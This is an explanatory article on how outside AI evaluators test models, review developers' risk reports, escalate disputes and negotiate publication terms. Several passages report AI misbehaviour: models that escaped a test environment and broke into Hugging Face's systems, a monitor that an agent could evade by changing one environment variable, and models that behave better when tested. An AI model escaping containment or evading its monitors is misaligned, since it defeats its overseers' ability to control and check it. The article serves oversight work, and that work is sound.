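# What outside AI evaluators can do when a developer will not correct its safety reporting

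## How outside evaluators work with AI developers

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or reviews the company's claims about their risks. These companies, usually called developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Evaluators look for signs that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or that it might work against the intentions of the people who run it.

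Developers also run such tests and publish the results in safety reports. A safety report is any document in which a developer states what it knows about a model's risks. The most familiar kind is the system card, which comes out with a new model and often summarises outside evaluators' results in a few lines. In a newer kind, the risk report, the developer argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level.

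The developer chooses the evaluator, controls its access, and usually writes the document where the public learns the result. An evaluator can therefore know that a published statement is wrong but be unable to change it.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification and is quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, measures how much work a model can do on its own and reviews risk reports. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. SecureBio covers biology, and Transluce studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Commercial firms in the field include Goodfire, which analyses the internal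 workings of models, and Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

Outside evaluators are funded in different ways. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or in free use of its models, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the result. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

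Accenture has a separate business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. In an open letter of 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers asked that evaluators have no significant commercial business of this kind with the companies they examine. METR also has critics. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

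Refusing money solves only part of the problem, because an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, are publicly funded government bodies, and OpenAI lists its work with them separately from its third-party assessments. Being part of government does not in itself give an institute the power to compel developers. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, testing before release was voluntary when the US institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) took on the company as a testing partner, and developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute.

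### Three kinds of work

Testing a model is the oldest of these. The evaluator receives a version of the model before release, runs its own tasks on it and scores the answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. It gave testers early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. Testers in biology and cybersecurity also got versions with fewer safeguards, because they can learn little about what a model is able to do when it refuses to answer. Some organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

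An evaluator can also review the developer's argument without repeating its experiments. OpenAI arranged this kind of review for gpt-oss, two models whose weights it released for anyone to download. To test whether a malicious actor could make the models dangerous by retraining them, OpenAI had retrained them itself. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors its methods and results. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

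METR does similar work on Anthropic's risk reports. For its review of a pilot report in 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Much of the evidence in such reviews is not public. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public material, including a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that reviews of this type are also weak because documents describe a system as its designers intended it, which may differ from the system that is running.

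Outside evaluators can also investigate incidents after they happen. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, went to OpenAI to find out how the models had behaved. They initially had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There were also so many records that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

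### From a test result to a published line

The outside test of GPT-4 in early 2023 is a simple example. METR, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined early versions of the model for dangerous abilities, including power-seeking.

The evaluator and the developer first sign a contract, which normally includes a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and sets out what the evaluator will test and what it may later publish. The main danger at this stage is that both sides overlook a risk, which then will not show up in the results. They can widen the scope later only if both agree.

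An evaluator's finding can be true of the model version it tested but false of the version the developer releases. ARC never had access to the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, and it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks). The released version had improvements relevant to the abilities ARC was testing, such as a longer context length, so ARC's findings about the early version might not have applied to it. Only the developer can provide the release version, but the evaluator can state exactly which version it tested.

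Evaluators also need enough time. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days of testing before the release of OpenAI's Astra model. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and then got four, according to its disclosure, which NPR reported. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Evaluators also make mistakes in testing. A scoring method may be biased, or the result may depend on a prompt's wording. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Evaluators can correct these errors by rerunning the test if they still have access to the model. The developer knows its own system and may notice the errors first, which is one good reason for the next step.

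An evaluator can report its findings privately to the developer. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. One weakness was in how the monitoring identified the source of activity. An agent could change a single environment variable (a setting that a program reads from its surroundings) and cause its traffic to be misclassified, which made the monitor much less likely to check it. METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report on the exercise, and only some METR staff saw a redacted version. Some of the weaknesses have since been patched. A developer can misjudge how serious a finding is or fix the problem badly, and the evaluator will only discover this if it can test again.

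METR also said publicly that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's risk report on sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. Outsiders cannot check that judgement against the 26 pages.

The developer reviews an evaluator's text before publication. OpenAI says it reviews and approves its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It has also asked for time to fix problems before findings come out, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The review can catch an evaluator's error, but redacting confidential information can also weaken a correct finding.

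METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but not METR's broadest conclusions about risk. METR had the right to disclose this, so readers at least know that evidence is missing. Whether another evaluator could disclose such redactions depends on its contract.

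The finding may then reach the public through the system card, where the developer writes the summary. NPR notes that such summaries can include very little about how the evaluators got their results. The summary may also omit a caveat or make a narrow result sound broad. The evaluator can ask for changes, but the developer decides whether to make them.

The GPT-4 system card did include the caveats. It said that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's riskier abilities. If OpenAI had left this out, METR would have had no right to tell the public.

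The other way is for the evaluator to publish its own report. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports on OpenAI's models after the company's review. An evaluator with editorial control, meaning the final say over a report's conclusions and wording, can correct its own text when it finds a mistake. It still cannot change the system card, so the two documents may contradict each other until the developer corrects the card.

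### Access by agreement

Some readers of the GPT-4 system card took METR for an auditor, and METR later corrected them. It wrote that its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude consisted of "informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations". METR did all of this work under NDA and lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. Nobody had formally committed to using the results in release decisions, and METR had no standing arrangement to evaluate future models. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked developers' safety practices, observed that METR seemed to have had no special access after the first half of 2023.

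By 2026 evaluators saw much more. METR published reviews of two Anthropic risk reports that spring. Its March exercise on Anthropic's monitoring was the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for embedded assessments because some risks depend on how a developer uses its own models, and a tester who only sends questions to a model from outside cannot see that. The environment variable is a fair example, since METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues count the Hugging Face investigation as the second embedded assessment and concede that both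 were short and narrow and involved very few people.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on all leading developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). He committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise later that month. Neither pledge came with settled rules, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

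Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to the pledge. Since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, for example, is on the lowest of three tiers, where it has a narrow task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

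On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first phase with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It falls well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than the pledge. Transluce, a nonprofit, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides each request.

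All of this access depends on the developer's consent. A few new laws, such as Illinois' SB 315, call for outside audits, but none of these evaluators gained access by invoking one. The agreements can also be short. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not yet settled the details.

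## When a disputed report becomes a refusal to correct

Because evaluators need the developer's consent for access, they normally begin by asking it to fix a mistake. This can work well. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 minor and six significant ones in an early version. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so the totals probably understate how many of the original ones Anthropic had dealt with.

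Publishing a disagreement or withdrawing from the work is riskier, since the evaluator may lose its access. Before doing either, an evaluator should be sure that it faces a refusal to correct. A refusal to correct is a developer's decision, or its failure to act by a fixed date, that leaves a material error uncorrected after a correction request. A correction request is a specific written request that the developer change a statement in a safety report.

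### An invented example: 12 successes in 40 runs

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new model can break into a small test network without human help. It runs the test 40 times and records 12 successes, or 30%. The developer's system card describes the evaluator's test and reports four successes in 40, or 10%. The developer had read the transcripts, decided that eight of the successes were really failures, and changed the scores without saying so.

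The two figures imply very different risks. If an attacker could try five times, and each try had the same independent chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 83% at the evaluator's rate (1 − 0.7⁵) and about 41% at the system card's rate (1 − 0.9⁵).

Chance cannot explain the gap between 12 successes and four, because both counts come from the same 40 runs and only the scoring changed. The developer might still reply, correctly, that 40 runs is a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 18% to 45% for 12 successes and 4% to 23% for four.

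The developer may still have had a good reason to change the scores. Perhaps the evaluator had left a password in the test files by mistake, and the model used it in those eight runs. Even then, the developer is wrong to present four in 40 as the evaluator's result in the system card. It could give both figures and explain the difference.

### What counts as a refusal

A developer has refused to correct its report when all of these conditions hold:

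1. The evaluator has identified a particular statement, such as a sentence or a figure.
2. It has given the developer evidence that the statement is wrong.
3. The error is material, meaning large enough to change what a reasonable reader would conclude about the risk.
4. The request has reached someone who can change the text.
5. The developer has rejected the request, or has let a fixed date pass with the error still in place.

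Materiality is probably the hardest condition to apply. METR's reviews of Anthropic grade each issue as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not change the report's key conclusion, whereas a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion. Critical issues are clearly material, and significant ones may be too, because a reader can reasonably lose some confidence in a conclusion without dropping it. In the invented example, a system card saying that the model "rarely" breaks into the network would be defensible if the rate were 10% but misleading if it were 30%. The error would be material even if the developer would have released the model anyway.

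A partial correction can also leave the error in place. If the developer only added a footnote saying that it "applied additional quality checks" to the scores, readers would still believe that the evaluator had found a 10% success rate. If the card gave both figures and the reason for the difference, the factual error would be corrected, though the evaluator might still consider the reason poor.

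The conditions do not require bad faith. A developer can miss the date for a correction because a lawyer is nervous or because the team is busy with the next release. The evaluator usually cannot tell why, and the uncorrected report misleads readers either way.

### Disputes that fall short of a refusal

Some disputes that look factual depend on judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to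 have been crossed.

Whether a model has crossed the threshold depends on how much acceleration counts as dramatic, and the measurements are rough. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is also for a date three months after the one Anthropic's August report covers. Anthropic could reject METR's view of the threshold without refusing to correct anything. If Anthropic had written that METR agreed with it about the threshold, METR could have asked for a correction, because that would have been a false statement about METR's findings.

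Omissions are hard to challenge because the report may contain no false sentence to point to. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its classifiers, the automatic filters that block help with biological weapons, had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 contractors had held 133 million conversations on these platforms. An internal setting meant only for employees had disabled the blocking and the logging. Anthropic published its February risk report while these filters were still off, and the report did not treat the platforms as a source of risk, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026).

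The February report was therefore incomplete on a serious matter. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time. The omission was therefore hardly a refusal to correct. After finding the problem, Anthropic used a model to search the affected conversations. The search flagged 1,197 suspicious transcripts, and Anthropic found no clear malicious use.

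The August report also had an omission, and this time Anthropic knew about it. The company had given its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and asked it to review the report's honesty. The review described the report as mostly candid but criticised it for leaving out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it.

An outside evaluator that learns of an incident missing from a developer's safety report could request a correction if it can name a sentence that the omission makes misleading, such as a claim that the safeguards worked without serious failures. Otherwise, it can still ask the developer to disclose more. A developer that declines to do so may be too secretive, but it has not left a false statement in place.

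Even heavy redaction can be justified. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company's heavy cuts to METR's 100-page assessment of its AI research made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers may think McCandlish struck the wrong balance, but the table gives them some idea of what he held back.

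An evaluator can judge a developer's redactions to the developer's own report, as METR did for Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic asked METR to assess the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden material mattered to any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions justified but recommended that Anthropic summarise the hidden material on how much more capable Claude Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic then disclosed in the final report that it had shared an estimate of the increase in computing power with METR.

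In the invented example, the developer could reasonably redact the technique the model used to break into the network. Confidentiality would be a poor excuse for reporting four in 40, since publishing the number 12 would reveal nothing about the technique.

A slow reply is easy to mistake for a refusal. On 25 March, METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements with part of the February 2026 risk report. On 27 April, the public version still contained a sentence that METR considered inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to change it, and METR's account of the exchange mentions no deadline for doing so.

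### METR and the missing survey answer

The disputed sentence was about a staff survey. Anthropic's report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's tests of autonomous ability were no longer useful because its models already scored near the top. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

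Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. Five had at first chosen an answer other than the lowest, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no.

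METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* proposed stating, more accurately, that one participant had not directly answered and the other fifteen had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR graded the error as significant.

METR's larger objection was that even an accurately reported survey could not support the conclusion. An employee who thought there was a 1% chance and one who thought there was a 49% chance would have had to tick the same box. Staff read in the survey's opening line that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out" a higher risk level, which might have nudged them towards reassuring answers. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately.

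The argument also had a gap that no survey could fill, because Anthropic had asked only whether the model could fully automate AI research. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress well before that, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people set only the overall direction.

METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was substantially automating any risky field of science. Much of this evidence appeared only after the model's release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

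An evaluator that shares the developer's conclusion cannot sensibly ask the developer to change it. It can ask the developer to correct the sentence about the survey, which misdescribes the answers. It can also say that the argument is weak, but that is a judgement, and the developer may disagree in good faith.

On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original addressed the report as it then stood, and the updated version assumed that Anthropic would make two changes. Anthropic would make clear that one respondent had never directly answered the question, and it would add the word "modest" when describing the software improvements, because leaving it out slightly overstated the survey's result.

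The updated review accordingly dropped one significant and one minor issue, and said that METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence. The rest of the verdict stayed the same, including the finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The edits would have fixed the description of the survey without making the survey better evidence.

METR published both versions on 8 May and recommended that readers use the original. This seems wise, because if the expected edits never came, the updated review would describe a document that did not exist.

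In March, METR had also published two reviews of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic had already given METR a revised document, dated 3 March, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match its content. By contrast, METR only anticipated the changes to the survey passage.

Neither METR's May post nor its list of publications up to early November confirms that Anthropic made the edits. METR had promised a further review if the updated public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions, but not if Anthropic changed nothing, so the lack of a third review is weak evidence either way.

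In the autumn, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The first review, on 20 October, covered misalignment, the risk that a model works against its developer's intentions. A heading in thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* suggests that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. The November review covered automated research again. Its main criticism was about the early warning threshold, and that criticism does not show whether Anthropic had fixed the survey.

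METR appears to have had better evidence by then. In the spring it had recommended that Anthropic track measures such as algorithmic efficiency (how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing) and spending on research inputs. In the autumn Anthropic gave METR historical data on algorithmic efficiency and the cost of running its AI agents, according to a list of METR's sources that thezvi reproduced. METR also used staff surveys again and still found them hard to interpret. The new data partly addresses the complaint about thin evidence, at least for METR, but it does not show that Anthropic corrected the February report.

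The available evidence suggests this was an expected correction. METR identified the sentence, explained the error, offered a replacement and reached people at Anthropic who could act. It is arguable whether the error was material, because METR thought the key conclusion still held. There is no sign that Anthropic rejected the change, but there was also no deadline after which further delay would have counted as a refusal.

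### Taking the request up through the company

The people who wrote the report are usually the right ones to ask first, because they know where the number came from and can often change it quickly. Anthropic has sometimes named them, as it did for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), where it also named the two employees who wrote the internal review. During its review of the February 2026 report, METR could talk to Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. Such a channel is a good place to clear up a misunderstanding, but a correction request should be a separate document, because a busy team can easily overlook a chat message.

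The people who wrote the report may also be the least willing to admit the mistake, or they may lack the authority to change a published report. The evaluator then needs to take the dispute to someone more senior. Charnock and colleagues discuss four possible arrangements for this, ranging from no formal procedure to reporting the dispute to a government body.

Without a formal procedure, evaluators tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides how to respond. This seems to be how METR's March 2026 exercise at Anthropic worked. Anthropic acted quickly on some findings, and took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left the calls of some subordinate AI agents unmonitored. But Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no formal escalation process if Anthropic had declined to fix the weaknesses.

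The quick fix is encouraging, though it may be weak evidence of how a developer would treat a correction request. Anthropic had its own reasons to want working monitors, but a developer has much less to gain from replacing a reassuring number in its system card with a worrying one.

A better arrangement is to make a named senior safety employee formally accountable for the response. At Anthropic this could be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. A named person is harder to bypass than a team inbox, and developers can add the duty to an existing job. However, that officer may also want to play down a difficult finding, or may lack the standing to insist on a costly change. If the officer approved the disputed statement, they have a further conflict of interest, and the evaluator should be able to go straight to the level above.

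That level is the board of directors or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues give as examples OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors. Such a body can help only if it is independent of management and can compel action, and an evaluator can't assume either.

Anthropic's trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but did not, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's safety policy also gives senior executives, the board and the trust a say over large advances in capability, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Neither is the power to order a change to a published sentence. Before starting work, an evaluator should find out whether the oversight body will accept outside complaints and what it can do about them.

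Charnock and colleagues recommend combining these steps. Findings would go to the senior safety employee, and serious or unresolved concerns to the oversight body. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepted and its reasons for declining the others. This publication requirement would be particularly useful in a dispute over a correction, because the developer would have to respond. Charnock and colleagues also recommend escalating particularly serious cases to government, but acknowledge that this may be difficult to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

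The paper says that the oversight body needs clear escalation thresholds, but notes in a footnote that it does not examine which criteria to use. The phrase "serious or unresolved" is too vague to settle an argument between an evaluator that wants to go to the board and a developer that thinks the matter is still under discussion.

For correction requests, the conditions for a refusal can fill much of this gap. The contract could require that a material correction request go to the safety officer if the authors reject it or miss the deadline, and then to the board if the officer does the same. The evaluator and the developer would then not have to agree that the situation was serious in some general sense. They could still disagree about whether the error was material, and the simplest solution is probably to let the evaluator decide that for the purpose of escalation. If the developer could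 veto an escalation, it might keep a real error from the board, whereas a mistaken escalation would take only about an hour of the board's time.

Evaluators can check a correction to a system card more easily than a fix to a technical weakness. Charnock and colleagues observe that visiting evaluators may not learn whether a developer has dealt with a concern until their next review, but a system card is public, so evaluators can check it on the day of the deadline.

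### Writing the request

The evaluator in the invented example could send the following request on Friday 5 March:

> Your system card reports four successes in 40 runs (10%) of our network intrusion test. We recorded 12 successes (30%) in the same runs on the same version of the model. The attached table gives our score for every run. We believe that you changed the scores of runs 3, 7, 11, 16, 22, 29, 34 and 38, which we counted as successes under the rule we agreed before testing, that the model had to read the target file without human help. The difference is material because the card concludes from the lower figure that the model rarely succeeds. Please replace the figure with "12 successes in 40 runs (30%)" and revise that conclusion. If you think the eight runs should count as failures, please publish both figures and your reason for the change. Please also add a dated note saying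 what you corrected. Please publish the correction, or send us a written decision with reasons, by 17:00 on Friday 12 March. If you need more time, please tell us why before then and mark the figure as disputed in the meantime. If we have received neither a correction nor an agreed new date by the deadline, we will treat the request as refused and send it to your senior safety officer.

The request gives the developer two ways to correct the record, which matters because the evaluator may be wrong about the eight runs. If the evaluator did leave a password in the test files, the developer can say so, and the evaluator should then withdraw or qualify its own figure. Either way, the developer cannot keep presenting its own score as the evaluator's.

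Sometimes the developer says it has a good reason for the change but cannot reveal it. The evaluator can then ask for an attestation, a formal confirmation of a fact that the evaluator may cite. Here the developer might confirm that it excluded the eight runs because of a fault in the test environment, without describing the fault. An attestation is weaker than seeing the evidence, and the system card should still give both figures.

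The evaluator also needs to keep its evidence, which is easy if it ran the test on its own computers. An evaluator working inside the developer's offices may not be allowed to take copies away. Charnock and colleagues list limits on copying and on keeping notes among the security measures a contract might contain. If the evaluator can't take copies, the request should identify each record by its location in the developer's systems and ask the developer to preserve it. An agreement made before the assessment could also place the records in escrow with a neutral third party.

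Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could recommend deadlines for fixing problems, but do not propose a length. In the invented example, the developer already has the transcripts and only has to check eight of them, so five working days seems generous. A dispute about a whole argument takes longer. METR's review of the February 2026 risk report took about nine weeks from its official start to publication. If the system card is not out yet, the deadline should fall before the release date, since many people will read the card only once, on the day the model appears.

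An evaluator should usually agree to one extension if the developer gives a new date and a specific reason, such as "The engineer who rescored the runs is back on Tuesday" rather than "We are still looking into it." A few days' delay does little harm if the card already marks the figure as disputed.

If the authors refuse, the evaluator should send the safety officer the original request, the reply and a short explanation of what is still wrong. The officer may need less time than the authors did because the evidence is already organized. The evaluator can then send the same file to the board with the officer's decision added. Agreeing at the start on a final date for the whole process helps, because otherwise each new level of review could extend the deadline while the wrong figure stays public.

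The developer has refused to correct its report once someone with authority over the text rejects the request or lets the deadline pass. A later appeal to the board may reverse that decision, but the evaluator can treat it as a refusal in the meantime. The evaluator's agreements with the developer determine whether it can tell anyone outside the company.

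## What the contract lets an evaluator publish

In the invented example, the developer has rejected the correction request, and its system card still gives the evaluator's result as four successes in 40 runs. The evaluator has its own score for every run and wants to publish the real figure of 12. Whether it can depends on a few clauses in the contract it signed before testing.

### The clauses, applied to 12 in 40

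The confidentiality clause usually covers non-public information that an evaluator learns through the engagement. This may include the evaluator's own results, since they describe a model that was still secret at the time. If the contract has no other terms on publication, the evaluator probably has to keep the 12 to itself. Even writing that the card misreports its work could be a breach, because that would reveal that the true result was different. The evaluator can avoid much of this trouble if the contract states that scores from its own tests are not the developer's confidential information.

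The law limits what such a clause can forbid, but an evaluator that breaches a valid one risks being sued and losing its access. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. This would cover findings that the evaluator reports through the agreed process, so it would be little help to an evaluator that had skipped a required step.

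One such step is pre-publication review, which gives the developer time to read a draft and point out mistakes or confidential details. If the review has a fixed end date and the evaluator makes the final decision on what to publish, the developer can delay publication of the number 12 but can't prevent it. The delay may be useful, because the developer could explain the eight disputed runs before the evaluator accuses anyone. During the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agreed to two extra visits so that the evaluators could resolve questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report.

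Approval is a much stronger right, because the evaluator cannot publish until the developer agrees. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a standard NDA, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, as METR disclosed in a note at the top. In the invented example, the evaluator would need the developer to approve a statement that the developer's own system card is wrong, and the developer could block publication by not answering the email.

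A redaction clause lets the developer remove certain information, and its effect depends on how the contract defines that information. If the clause covers only security-sensitive details, the developer can remove the technique the model used to break into the network but has to leave the number 12. If it covers anything non-public, the developer can remove the number too.

Attestation matters for facts the evaluator cannot check. The evaluator scored the 40 runs itself, so it does not need the developer to confirm the 12. It might need an attestation to publish the developer's explanation for changing the scores.

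The right to describe the engagement's terms is more limited. With this right alone, the evaluator could tell readers that it had tested the model and that its contract prevented it from discussing the results. Readers would still not know that the success rate was 30%, though they would have some reason to be cautious about the 10% reported in the system card.

Finally, an exit clause lets the developer block the findings altogether. In the version Charnock and colleagues discuss, the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the engagement. The developer in the example could read a draft containing the 12 and then use the clause. The public would be left with a system card that has the wrong result and a notice that a test took place. If the contract allowed a silent exit, the public would not get the notice either.

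Exit clauses may persuade a nervous developer to take part in an assessment it would otherwise refuse. That is a fair reason to let a developer keep results private if it has said nothing about them, but a poor one once it has cited the test in its own system card, because it has already chosen to make the result public and has reported it incorrectly.

The dispute would have been prevented if the developer had committed in advance to reproduce the evaluator's independently written report in its model card, without redactions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, listed this commitment as a possible answer when it asked AI companies which publication terms their outside evaluators had worked under. With that commitment in place, the developer could still have disagreed with the evaluator's scoring, but its objections would have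 appeared next to the evaluator's own text.

### Five sets of terms

The terms that METR and Apollo Research accepted in 2026 vary widely, even between engagements at the same company. The last column shows how each set of terms would apply to the invented example.

| Engagement | Who controlled publication | What the developer could remove | Could the evaluator publish the 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
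| METR's Frontier Risk Report, covering February to March | METR, but companies could leave silently before approving the release of any non-public information | Any non-public information about itself | Only if the company released the figure |
| METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident | The evaluators wrote a detailed report | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of scope and terms | Only if OpenAI left it in |
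| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot at OpenAI, published 22 October | The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions | Probably not |
| METR's autumn agreement with Anthropic | METR, with no approval or veto by Anthropic | Narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question each use | Yes |
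| Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Probably |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

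METR therefore had editorial control over its conclusions, but the companies controlled many of the facts it could cite to support them. METR said that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It linked these choices, and the offer of a silent exit, to its need for good working relationships. Because of the silent exit, readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and dropped out.

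METR considered the terms better than earlier ones, which required it to submit some reports for approval. That seems right, although the new terms would have helped little in a dispute like the one in the example. A company that had reported four successes probably would not want to release the 12. METR could have said that a redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions, unless the company had already left the project.

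The two engagements at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 involved the same evaluators but had different publication terms. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had a very broad right to redact, as Charnock and colleagues point out, but it could not remove the agreed account of the engagement's scope and terms. The published report also discussed the significance of the redactions. With both, readers could at least judge how far to trust what remained.

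The monitoring pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from each organisation. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood said that, unlike in some previous evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and that they expected more transparency in future. Of the five sets of terms, these are the weakest for correcting a public error. An evaluator in the same position probably could not publish the figure of 12. If OpenAI cut a sentence about it from the summary, the evaluator could not tell readers that anything was missing.

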